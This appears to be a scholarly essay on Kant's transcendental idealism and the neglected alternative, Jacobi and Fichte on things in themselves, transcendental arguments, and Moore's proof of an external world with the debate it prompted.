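H. A. Pistorius, a reviewer of Kant, raised the objection in the 1780s, but people now associate it with Friedrich Adolf Trendelenburg, a nineteenth-century German philosopher. Specht, in *F.A. Trendelenburg and the Neglected Alternative*, explains that Trendelenburg accepted most of Kant's argument. He agreed that we have an a priori intuition of space and that it comes from our minds, but he found "not a hint of a proof" that space could not also be objective. He summarized Kant as arguing that space is necessary and universal, therefore a priori, therefore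 subjective, and therefore not objective. Trendelenburg rejected only the last step. Specht calls the summary crude, partly because it leaves out Kant's reasons for thinking that space is an intuition, but agrees that Kant denied that space exists apart from us.

In *Subject-Dependence and Trendelenburg's Gap*, Rosefeldt states the objection that Kant concludes that things in themselves are not in space, when his argument shows at most that we can never know whether they are. If Kant argued this way, he made the same mistake as someone who infers that there is no external world because nobody can know whether there is one. Suppose that our minds would arrange everything in space whatever things in themselves were like. Then the fact that things look spatial is no evidence either that they really are or that they aren't.

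Trendelenburg had his own theory of how the two spaces come to match. He thought motion occurs both in the mind and in the world, and produces space in both. When we think of the shortest path between two points, we draw a line in thought, and we can then draw one on paper. He wanted such a theory because he regarded Kant's view as a kind of scepticism that confines us to our own representations, when we want to know the thing and "not ourselves". But the objection does not depend on the theory, since it requires only that Kant had not ruled out a match.

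Kuno Fischer, a historian of philosophy, defended Kant in 1865, and he and Trendelenburg fell into a long quarrel that produced works such as *Anti-Trendelenburg*. Fischer argued that if there were a real space outside us, the space in our minds would be only a copy of it. We would have to learn from experience how accurate the copy was, and geometry would lose its certainty. Trendelenburg answered that the inner space is a counterpart of the outer one, not a copy. He compared the two to the strophe and antistrophe of a Greek chorus, which share a metre although the dancers move in opposite directions. This explains how the spaces could match without one being derived from the other, but we could be sure that they do match only if we already accepted his theory of motion.

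### Does geometry rule out the alternative?

Fischer's appeal to geometry resembles an argument that Paul Guyer finds in Kant himself. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* (2004), Guyer says that the neglected alternative is a genuine possibility, and that Kant meant to exclude it by appealing to necessary truth. We can set out the reasoning like this:

1. The truths of geometry are necessarily true of everything they are true of.
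2. Suppose that space is both the form of our experience and a feature of things in themselves.
3. Geometry is then necessarily true of our representations, because we cannot represent outer things in any other way.
4. It is also true of things in themselves, but they do not depend on how we represent them, so they only happen to fit it.
5. So geometry is not necessarily true of everything it is true of, which contradicts step 1.
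6. So space is not a feature of things in themselves.

In the passage that Guyer cites, Kant asks how the conditions under which you construct a triangle could necessarily belong to a triangle that exists apart from you. Likewise, the baker's dough could have been any shape, even though the biscuits have to be stars.

On this reading, Kant inferred Non-spatiality from the necessity of geometry, which he thought we know, and not from ignorance. Guyer does not defend the argument, which he says relies on "a dubious claim about necessary truth". Step 1 is much stronger than Kant's examples support. They suggest at most that any triangle we could experience must obey the rules of geometry, which leaves open whether something we could not experience happens to obey them too.

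Trendelenburg doubted that Kant was entitled even to the weaker claim. If geometry holds because of how human minds work, it depends on a contingent fact about us, and perhaps we will one day experience things in two dimensions or four. Kant could reply that geometry is still necessary for beings with our form of experience, and that he never claimed more. But Specht thinks Kant cannot rule out a change in this form, since by Kant's own account we do not know the nature of the self that underlies it.

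Many later philosophers also reject Kant's starting point. Mathematicians can deduce theorems from axioms without observation, but those proofs don't show whether physical space fits the axioms. Einstein's general theory of relativity gives space a geometry that differs slightly from Euclid's, and physicists accept the theory because of their observations.

### Considering things without their shoes

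Henry Allison tries to defend Non-spatiality without claiming anything about a hidden realm. On his reading, things in themselves are the same tables and trees we know, considered without regard to the special conditions under which human beings know them. They are not further objects behind the tables and trees.

Allison uses the term "epistemic condition" for a representation that we must use to know an object. Any mind that receives information through senses and sorts it under concepts needs some very general concepts, such as cause and substance. Human minds also need space, but we can conceive of such a mind that does not. When we consider a table only as an object for any mind that senses and uses concepts, we leave space out. According to Allison, this is all it means to say that the table is not spatial in itself.

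James Van Cleve objects that ignoring something does not remove it. "Consider me apart from my shoes", he writes, and asks whether he is then barefoot. Guyer makes a similar point about an employer who ignores a job applicant's sex. The employer makes no judgement about it, rather than judging that the applicant has none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more careful version of Allison's claim. We should say only "it is not true that, considered in this general way, tables are spatial", rather than "considered in this general way, tables are non-spatial". This meets the objection about the shoes, but it is so weak that someone could accept it while believing that every possible object is in space, because it requires only that the idea of a mind with senses and concepts is more general than the idea of a mind like ours.

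Allison can reply that there is no way things are apart from every standpoint, so nobody can sensibly ask whether tables are *really* in space. If so, Kant does not infer a denial from ignorance, because he denies nothing about a reality beyond all standpoints. But this reply is a substantial claim about reality, and it is unclear where Kant argues for it. Karl Ameriks also points out that Kant often describes things in themselves as more fundamental than appearances, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as ordinary tables considered more abstractly.

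### Left, right and round

Rosefeldt answers Trendelenburg differently. A ball that moves to the left from the goalkeeper's point of view may move to the right from the striker's. Once people understand this, they will not ask whether the ball might also be moving to the left in itself, because moving to the left is always relative to a point of view. This kind of dependence is less obvious with some words. A person who has never left one time zone may not realise that when a concert begins at five o'clock in London, it is six in Berlin.

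On this reading, Kant discovered that to call a table round or two metres long is to say that it appears so to beings with our form of experience. Things in themselves cannot have such features apart from any relation to those beings, so Kant did not neglect a real alternative on which they do.

If "round" does work like "to the left", this is a good reply, and it does not argue from ignorance. But we discover that "left" depends on us by walking to the other side of the pitch, and we discover time zones by travelling. We cannot discover that "round" depends on us in this way, because we never take up another form of experience. Rosefeldt says that Kant's reason was philosophical, and that Kant thought nothing else could explain our a priori knowledge of objects. The reply therefore depends on much the same claims about geometry as Guyer's version. Trendelenburg could also rephrase his objection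 to say that, even if "round" expresses a relation to us, things in themselves might have other features, arranged in a pattern that matches the shapes and distances we experience.

### Langton on what we are missing

Rae Langton agrees with Allison that Kant is not describing two sets of objects, but thinks Allison loses something important, since Kant wrote as if we are missing out by not knowing things in themselves. Langton explains this by distinguishing a thing's intrinsic properties, which it has independently of other things, from its relational ones, such as being an aunt. On her reading, things in themselves are substances with intrinsic properties, and we know only how they are related to other things, including ourselves.

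This removes the conflict between Humility and Non-spatiality. I can know that being an aunt is not an intrinsic property without knowing any aunt's intrinsic properties. Similarly, if being in space is relational, we can know that it is not among the intrinsic properties of things without knowing what those are. Langton can cite Kant's statement that what we learn through intuition "contains nothing but mere relations".

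One objection to this reading is that Kant also denied that space represents things in themselves in their relations to one another. Langton has replied that Kant meant only relations that follow from intrinsic properties, as one person's being taller than another follows from their heights. If she is right, Non-spatiality is a weaker claim than it seemed. It means that space does not represent the intrinsic properties of things outside our minds, but it allows that those things have something to do with space.

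### Jacobi's dare

Kant's early critics attacked Existence as well. Kant relied on it to distinguish his view from Berkeley's, after Christian Garve and J. G. H. Feder wrote in the first review of the *Critique* that the two views were much the same. He answered that only the form of experience comes from us, while its content, sensation, comes from things in themselves affecting us. But for all Kant said he could know, the cause of sensation might be God, as Berkeley believed. So even if Existence is true, there may be nothing outside all minds.

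Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi thought that Kant needed to assume things in themselves but was not entitled to. His best-known remark about Kant is that he himself had to assume the thing in itself to enter Kant's system, but could not stay in it with that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi* credits him with asking whether philosophers had forgotten the difference between the conditions for conceiving of something and the conditions for its existence.

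Jacobi asked what causes our sensations. Suppose tables do. Tables are appearances, and on the usual reading of Kant they exist at least partly because we experience them. But nothing can help cause an experience that its own existence depends on. Suppose instead that things in themselves cause our sensations. Then we are applying the concept of a cause to them, although Kant says this concept gives us knowledge only of things we can experience.

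Kant answers the second half of this dilemma by distinguishing between knowing something and merely thinking it, and he allows that we can *think* of things in themselves as causes. Bruno, in *Jacobi's Dare*, adds that Kant has to assume them, since we cannot make up the content of our sensations, and something must supply it. But being able to think that such causes exist does not entitle anyone to assert that they do. Kant also said that the word "appearance" implies something that appears. It does, just as "nephew" implies an aunt or an uncle, but we would first have to know that what we experience is an appearance in this sense. Someone who accepts the Chaos Hypothesis, on which nothing causes our experience, will deny that it is. Kant's Refutation of Idealism does not help, because he meant it to prove that there are objects in space, not that there are things in themselves.

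Jacobi concluded that a follower of Kant should not treat it as even probable that there are things outside us in the full sense, and should have the courage to assert "the strongest idealism that was ever professed". He hoped this would make Kant's view look absurd, and did not want anyone to adopt such an idealism. He was himself a realist who thought that our certainty about other bodies and minds comes from faith, not proof.

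Jacobi dares Kant to assert the strongest idealism, which is more than his objections justify. If Kant has no grounds for saying that there are things in themselves, he should stop saying it. But to deny that there are any, as the strongest idealism does, he would need grounds for the denial too.

### Did Fichte deny the thing in itself or stop talking about it?

Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Kant's most prominent successor in the 1790s, dropped the thing in itself. He called it a "pipe dream", a "non-thought" and "a concept perfectly absurd". In a passage that Bruno quotes, he argues that it is contradictory to ask what reality remains once we have set aside all reason, because the person asking has reason and wants a rational answer, and so has not set reason aside.

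This is close to Berkeley's argument about the unconceived tree, and it has the same weakness. A geologist has to use reason to ask what the Earth was like before there were rational beings, but can still get an answer.

Fichte's insults can be read in two ways. If "thing in itself" expresses no thought, then neither does "there are no things in themselves", and he should say nothing on the subject, as Carnap and Schlick later recommended. If the concept is absurd in the way that "round square" is, he can deny that anything fits it, but his denial would then rest on a contradiction and not on our ignorance. The passage about reason fits the first reading better, since he says there that philosophy only keeps us from believing we have gone beyond the sphere of our reason.

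Fichte might also have dropped the thing in itself because he could explain experience without it, just as physicists dropped the ether when they no longer needed it. Jacobi complained that Fichte's philosophy made objects a product of the self. He compared it to a knitted stocking, which may show flowers, the moon and stars but is only thread and the movements of the knitter's fingers. If Fichte's explanation is as good as Kant's, we don't need to mention things in themselves. That would support leaving them out (Sober's razor of silence), but not denying that they exist (his razor of denial).

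One can also give up Kant's unknowable things without giving up external ones. John McDowell argues in *Mind and World* that we should discard them in order to respect the independence of the ordinary world, because the independence of tables looks fraudulent next to theirs. He calls the result a consistent idealism, but he does not deny that tables exist whether or not anyone is thinking of them. Bruno objects that McDowell misreads Kant, who could say that tables are outside us in space without saying that they are things in themselves.

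### Meillassoux's argument from "we cannot know"

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux repeated Jacobi's dare in *After Finitude* (English translation 2008). His opponents, whom he calls correlationists, think that we have access only to the relation between thought and the world, and never to either by itself. They are more cautious than Kant, because they do not claim to know that there are things in themselves. In *Prison Break?*, Rutten (2024) defends their position and says that a correlationist does not know whether realism is true or everything is mental. A correlationist of this kind is a sceptic about the external world.

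Meillassoux begins with scientific statements about the time before humans. A correlationist will accept that an event happened then, but will add "for humans". Meillassoux thinks this takes away what the scientist meant, and he challenges correlationists to admit that they consider such statements illusory. Bruno replies that Meillassoux begs the question against Kant by assuming that a true statement about the distant past must describe reality apart from any possible experience. A correlationist who does not know what that reality is like also has no reason to call the statements illusory.

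His other argument attacks the words "we cannot know" directly:

1. Correlationists say that reality in itself may be as we think it is, or may be quite different.
2. If this is a reasoned position and not a mere opinion, they must be able to think of things as possibly being otherwise.
3. This possibility cannot exist only in relation to our thought. If it did, they would have no answer to an idealist who says that there is nothing beyond that relation.
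4. So they must hold that things really could be otherwise, whatever anyone thinks.
5. That is a claim about reality in itself, so they do not stop at "we cannot know".

Meillassoux accepts step 4 and builds a metaphysics on it, in which anything could change for no reason. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *After Finitude*, he treats this possibility as something we know rather than as a sign of our ignorance. Even if he is right, his argument does not support denying that there is an external world. He offers it to show that we can know something about a reality independent of us.

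Rutten replies that "possible" has two meanings here. Something may be possible *for all we know*, or it may be *really* possible, meaning that things could have been that way. Suppose Jo, who has never studied mathematics, sees a complicated formula on a blackboard. For all Jo knows, the formula is false. But it is a mathematical truth, so it could not have been false, and Jo's ignorance does not make its falsehood really possible. Correlationists need only say that, for all we know, reality is different from what we think, and step 4 does not follow from that.

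Meillassoux might return to step 3 and insist that possibility for all we know is too weak to use against the idealist. Whether it is too weak depends on what the idealist has said. If the idealist offers a proof that nothing exists beyond thought, a correlationist can respond by finding a mistake in it, just as a student can point out a gap in a proof without claiming that the theorem could have been false.

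Sceptics can use the same distinction against materialists, who reject the third step of the standard argument for scepticism because they think that experience without matter is impossible. Sceptics need only claim that, for all we know, our experience occurs without external things, not that this is really possible.

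## Can facts about our own minds prove that the world exists?

Deniers conclude from a limit on what we can know or think that there is no external world. Some realists have instead tried to prove that there is one, starting from a fact about our minds that even a sceptic accepts, such as that we have one experience after another. Philosophers call this a transcendental argument, meaning one that concludes that something must be so because thought or experience would otherwise be impossible.

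Kant gave the most famous argument from facts about our own minds to the existence of the world. In the preface to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he called it a scandal that philosophers had to accept the existence of things outside us merely on faith. He added a short passage to that edition, the Refutation of Idealism, to supply the missing proof. He aimed it at the problematic idealist, who is certain of having experiences but doubts whether there is anything in space.

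### Kant's two attempts

Mattey explains that Kant had tried a different argument in the first edition. As Kant understood the doubter's argument, we only infer outer things as the causes of our perceptions, and such inferences are always uncertain because an effect may have had some other cause. Kant answered that we perceive outer things directly, which he could say because he held that objects in space are only representations. Like Berkeley, he made things such as tables easier to know about by making them depend on us, though he admitted that it sounds strange to say that a thing can exist only in our representation of it.

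The second argument does not rely on this doctrine. Mattey sets it out in ten steps, which we can shorten to six:

1. I am aware of my experiences as having an order in time.
2. I can be aware of something's place in time only by relating it to something lasting that I perceive.
3. So I perceive something lasting, to which I relate my experiences.
4. This lasting thing cannot be one of my own representations, because they come and go, and I need something lasting to give them a place in time too.
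5. If it is not one of my representations, it is something actual outside me.
6. So I perceive something actual outside me.

Suppose I felt hungry this morning and bored this afternoon. Nothing in either feeling shows when it occurred. I can work out the order because I was hungry when the sun was low over the houses to the east, and bored when it was low over the houses to the west. Kant mentions the sun's motion relative to objects on the earth. The houses stay where they are while my feelings pass. If Kant is right, a sceptic who is sure of the order of their own experiences already relies on perceiving outer things.

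Mattey points out that the argument is very general. It shows only that inner experience as a whole depends on outer experience as a whole, not that any particular perception is genuine. So, like Putnam's argument, it would not rule out that someone put my brain in a vat last night.

### The weakest steps

A sceptic may refuse to grant step 1. To know that the hunger came before the boredom, I have to trust my memory, and a demon could have given me false memories. Horácio de Sá Pereira (2020), in *Disentangling Cartesian Global Skepticism from Cartesian Problematic External-World Idealism in Kant's Refutation*, notes that the scenarios in Descartes's first Meditation threaten memory as well as perception. The sceptic could therefore admit only that I *seem* to remember being hungry first. Kant might reply that a person who doubts this much cannot follow an argument from start to finish.

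Step 2 is also open to question. When I hear a tune, I seem to be aware that one note follows another without comparing either with anything lasting. A later experience can include a memory of an earlier one, and a chain of such memories might put my experiences in order. Alternatively, the lasting thing might be me. Kant answered that when we look inward we perceive only passing states, not a lasting self.

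Paul Guyer has a version of the argument that makes step 2 more plausible. Horácio de Sá Pereira calls it a causal reading, because it relies on outer things causing our mental states. Suppose I remember seeing a candle tall and seeing it short. I can't tell from the two images which came first. I can put them in order because I believe that there was one candle, that it burned down, and that it caused both experiences. This is a good account of how we often date our experiences. But the belief about the candle would help me just as much if it were false. Someone in a lifelong dream could use a dream candle to order the dream's events.

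The dream candle is also a problem for step 4. My representations come and go, but a brief experience can represent something that lasts, just as a photograph taken in a hundredth of a second can show a mountain. Kant himself recognised this distinction. So even if I need to *represent* something lasting, it does not follow that I perceive something that really lasts. According to Horácio de Sá Pereira, only a few Kant scholars still think that the Refutation defeats the sceptic of the first Meditation.

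### In what sense outside?

Kant says that "outside us" can mean either "in space" or "existing as a thing in itself, distinct from us". The conclusion of his Refutation of Idealism is about objects in space, which he took to be appearances, so the argument may not prove that anything exists independently of being experienced.

Scholars disagree about whether the Refutation concerns appearances, as Henry Allison and others think, or things in themselves, as Guyer and others think. Horácio de Sá Pereira sides with Guyer, citing notes in which Kant says that we also represent the thing outside us as a noumenon, or thing in itself. He concludes that the Refutation fails against a sceptic but is promising against someone who wonders whether outer things are really mental, since it shows that the ultimate nature of reality is not mental. But an unknowable thing in itself might still be a mind,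 such as Berkeley's God.

Kim (2024), in *The Meaning of 'Refutation' in Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, thinks that Kant was attempting something more modest. Kim compares the Refutation with an essay in which Kant "refutes" the supposed right of pirate publishers. The pirates reason that a buyer may do anything with a book, including print copies. Kant replies that they have confused the book as an object, which the buyer owns, with the book as a publisher's address to the public, which the buyer does not own. A refutation in this sense explains why a claim is attractive and exposes the mistake behind it, so that people suspend judgement, but it does not prove the opposite claim.

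According to Kim, Kant diagnosed a similar mistake in ethics. Some people reason that because we can never know whether anyone has acted purely from duty, nobody can act purely from duty. Kant, as Kim reads him, thought they were wrongly inferring a claim about what is possible from a claim about knowledge. People who infer that there is no external world because nobody can know of one make the same mistake.

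### Stroud's objection

In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised a general objection to transcendental arguments, which say that thought or language would be impossible unless a certain claim were true. A sceptic can always answer that it would be enough for us to *believe* the claim, or for it to *seem* true. The dreamer, for example, has to believe in the dream candle to put the dream in order, but the candle does not have to exist.

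One of Stroud's targets was an argument that P. F. Strawson published in 1959. Strawson observed that we think of the world as a single system of objects in space and time, and argued that we could not think of it this way unless we sometimes took an object to be one we had seen before, even though nobody had watched it in between. For example, I recognise my bicycle outside the station by its colour and a scratch on the frame. Strawson concluded that sceptics who doubt whether objects continue to exist unobserved reject something they need in order to state their doubt.

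Stroud replied that this shows only that we must have ways of deciding when to call a bicycle the same one, not that we are ever right. To show that we are sometimes right, Strawson would need to add that if we understand a claim, we can sometimes find out whether it is true. This is a form of verificationism, but someone who accepts it can use it against the sceptic directly, without Strawson's argument.

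Idealism could also close the gap between how we must represent objects in space and how they are. If these objects are partly the product of how our minds must represent them, it is no surprise that the two match. But objects that depend on our minds in this way do not make up an external world, so a proof that relied on idealism would not show that one exists.

Verificationism and idealism have also been useful to deniers, and the arguments on the two sides have much in common:

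| Argument | Premise about us | Linking premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From knowability | Nobody could know that there is an external world | Every truth could be known | There is no external world |
| Berkeley's tree | Nobody can conceive of a tree existing unconceived | What nobody can conceive of is impossible | No tree exists unconceived |
| Transcendental | Nobody can think without believing in an external world | What we must believe in order to think is true | There is an external world |

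All three linking premises require the world to fit our minds. Realists usually reject the first two because they see no reason it should. They cannot then accept the third without explaining why it is different.

### Replies to Stroud

Some philosophers reply that a belief cannot always take the place of the fact. If Putnam is right that people can refer to trees only if they have had some contact with trees, then merely believing that they have had it is not enough. Stroud's objection does not show that every transcendental argument fails, but a sceptic can reasonably ask of each one whether the belief would be enough without the fact. A sceptic will also ask how we know that Putnam's theory of reference is true.

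Another reply is to start from the stronger premise that I *know* the order of my past experiences. If I could know this only by perceiving lasting things, then I must actually perceive them, not merely seem to. But a sceptic may grant that I seem to know the order and deny that I do. A transcendental argument that starts from stronger premises about our minds can more easily establish that the world exists, but a sceptic is less likely to accept those premises.

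Many defenders of these arguments have therefore settled for a modest aim. Strawson later accepted Stroud's objection and said that the arguments show how our beliefs depend on one another. He added that nobody can give up believing in bodies, so it is pointless to argue for or against the belief. Stroud also came to think that a modest argument could be worth having. If nobody could have any beliefs without believing in an external world, then nobody could consistently conclude that other people's belief in one is false, because anyone who concluded this would share the belief. Similarly, I cannot sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although it may be raining when I don't believe it.

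If a modest argument succeeds, nobody can sincerely deny that there is an external world, and Sextus could not have suspended judgement about it. But the denial might still be true. Berkeley is a problem for the claim that belief in an external world is indispensable, since he seems to have thought well enough without believing in anything outside all minds. Perhaps people need only believe in lasting objects that they share with others. Berkeley kept that belief and explained it by appeal to God.

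### Moore's two hands

Kant tried to prove that the world exists from facts about the mind, and had difficulty doing so. In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) argued from the existence of his own hands. He quoted Kant's remark about the scandal, doubted that Kant had ended it, and rejected Kant's claim to have given the only possible proof. Moore said he could give many proofs, each perfectly rigorous.

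Moore spent most of the lecture explaining what "external" means before he gave a proof. He said that a pain is in my mind because it would be contradictory to suppose that this very pain existed while I was having no experience. It is not contradictory to suppose that my body existed at such a time, so my body is external to my mind. By "our minds" he meant those of human beings on earth, so even a dog's pain is external to our minds, although it is not to be met with in space.

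Moore then argued that bodies are external to all minds. If I call what I see a soap bubble, I imply that it could exist while nobody was having an experience, even if it in fact bursts the moment I look away. Moore thought that this was part of what it means to call something a real soap bubble, and that the same is true of a hand.

Once he had held up his hands, he named three conditions that a proof must meet:

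- The premise must differ from the conclusion. Moore's premise, that there is one hand here and another there, says more than his conclusion that two hands exist.
- The person giving the proof must know that the premise is true. Moore said that it would be absurd to suggest he did not know it.
- The conclusion must follow from the premise.

Moore compared his proof to settling whether a page contains three misprints. If one person doubts it, another can point and say "here's one, here's another, and here's another". People accept such proofs all the time. As proof that external things had also existed in the past, Moore pointed out that he had held up two hands not long before.

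Moore did not claim he could prove his premise. To do so, he would have had to prove that he was not dreaming. He said he had conclusive evidence that he was awake, but could not state all of it. He denied that we must accept on faith whatever we cannot prove, because he thought people know many things they cannot prove.

### Why one proof might not settle both questions

Moore said in his reply to Alice Ambrose, in Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), that he was arguing against people who deny that there is an external world, not against sceptics. He added that nobody could refute scepticism just by holding up a hand and claiming to know that it is a material thing.

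Raff (2019), in *The Point of Moore's Proof*, similarly distinguishes proving that something is true from proving that somebody knows it. "Here is a hand" implies that there is a hand, but not that anyone knows there is. So if Moore gives his speech in world M, where there are material hands, the denier is wrong even if nobody there knows which world they are in.

But Moore's second condition requires him to know his premise, although neither the premise nor the conclusion is about knowledge. If the sceptic is right, Moore does not know that he has hands, so by his own standard he has not given a proof, even though his premise is true and his conclusion follows. Similarly, a witness who says that a shop was open is talking about the shop and not about her eyesight. A lawyer can still discredit her testimony by showing that she couldn't see the shop from where she stood, but this doesn't show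 that the shop was closed.

### Wright's objection

Most critics think that Moore's proof is circular, though not because the premise merely repeats the conclusion. Crispin Wright has given the best-known version of this objection. It concerns how Moore knows his premise:

1. It looks and feels to Moore as if he is holding up a hand.
2. So there is a hand.
3. So there is an external world.

Wright holds that the experience in line 1 supports line 2 only if Moore already has reason to accept line 3. In one of Wright's comparisons, we see Jones put a cross on a piece of paper and infer that Jones has voted, and therefore that an election is taking place. The cross is a sign of voting only if we already have reason to think that there is an election, so we can't use it to discover that there is one. *Moore's Fourth Condition*, by Doulas, quotes the claim that to suppose that one knows Moore's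 premise by perception "is to presuppose that one already knows the conclusion".

Probabilistic reasoning gives Wright some support. Suppose that before looking at my hand I am 60% confident that I live in M and 40% confident that I live in N. Seeming to see a hand is equally likely in either world, so it leaves my confidence in M at 60%. But there can be an external hand only in M, so I cannot reasonably be more than 60% confident that there is one, however clearly I seem to see it. Moore's proof therefore cannot give me reason to be more confident in the external world than I was before.

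James Pryor disagrees with Wright about what perception requires. He thinks an experience of a hand justifies me in believing that there is a hand as long as I have no reason for doubt, and that I do not first need a reason to believe in an external world. On this view, Moore's argument has no structural flaw, but it is useless for persuading people who already doubt its conclusion, because their doubts will also make them distrust the experience. To fit this view with the calculation, Pryor would have to accept that we can reasonably be confident of living in M before we have any evidence for it. That would bring him closer to Wright, who thinks we may be entitled to trust in an external world without evidence.

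### Moore's own worries about circular proof

Doulas has found that Moore had been lecturing on this problem for years, although readers have often assumed that he missed it. In 1928–29 Moore said that a proof must not be circular, and that it is circular if the person giving it could not know the premise without first knowing the conclusion. One example he discussed was the argument that God exists because the Bible says so, and that we can trust the Bible because God inspired it. Nobody can know that God inspired the Bible without knowing that God exists.

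Shortly before the 1939 lecture, Moore compared this with the argument that the logician J. N. Keynes must have been alive in 1884, because he wrote the preface to a book that year. This seems a perfectly good reason. Yet Moore thought that nobody could know that Keynes wrote the preface in 1884 without knowing that he was alive then. Moore told his students that he could not find "anything clear to say" about why one argument was circular and the other was not.

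One possible answer is that a reader can find the date printed in the book without first settling whether Keynes was alive, and can learn both facts at once. We have no such independent evidence that God inspired the Bible. Wright and Pryor can then be seen as disagreeing about which argument Moore's proof resembles. Pryor thinks seeing a hand is like finding the date in the book, while Wright thinks we can learn about an external hand by seeing it only if we already trust that there is an external world.

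When Moore gave his famous proof a few months later, he left out the rule against this kind of circularity and required only that the premise differ from the conclusion. In June 1940 a correspondent asked him whether the proof begged the question, but Doulas found no reply. Doulas suggests that Moore was wavering between two kinds of proof. Some proofs can persuade a person who doubts the conclusion, while others only show what follows from things we already accept. If I know that a restaurant bill was $114.50 and that I added a 20% tip, I can calculate that I paid $137.40. The calculation would not persuade someone who insisted on a different total and so doubted the figures. Moore's proof works well as the second kind, but his comparison with the misprints suggests that he also expected it to settle doubts. Doulas admits that this explanation is speculative.

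### Was Moore arguing against idealists?

Scott Soames reads Moore's proof as ironic. Nobody who thought the external world needed a proof would be satisfied with this one, and Soames thinks Moore wanted to show that it needs none. Raff thinks Moore was only giving a counterexample to Kant's claim to have the one possible proof. The people who saw Moore's hands on 22 November 1939 learned by looking that his premise was true, and could deduce that there are external things without first refuting scepticism. But if Wright is correct, even they needed some prior reason to trust what they saw.

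Others accept Moore's statement that he was arguing against people who deny the external world. Thomas Baldwin is one of them, but he calls the proof "a total failure" as a refutation of idealism. Many idealists agree that several people can see the same hand, and that it can exist when none of them is looking. Mill would say that the unseen hand exists as a possibility of sensation.

*How to Read Moore's "Proof of an External World"* (Morris and Preti, 2015) connects Moore's lecture with his 1903 attack on idealism. Moore's unpublished drafts show that he repeatedly rewrote the long discussion of what "external" means, which many commentators skip. Morris and Preti think he was challenging idealists to say what more an external world would require, if they grant that hands can exist while nobody is having any experience. On this reading, Moore did not need to prove that reality is not mental.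 Morris and Preti do not claim that his case ultimately succeeds.

The challenge is fair to Mill, who has to explain what a possibility of sensation is when nobody is having the sensation. It is less effective against Berkeley, who never granted that hands could exist without being experienced, because he thought that God perceives them. Moore would say that Berkeley has misunderstood the word "hand", since a real hand is by definition able to exist while nobody, human or divine, is having an experience. But if the word does mean this, Berkeley can deny that Moore was holding up any hands. If it means only the familiar five-fingered thing, Berkeley can accept that there were two hands in the room and still deny that they were external.
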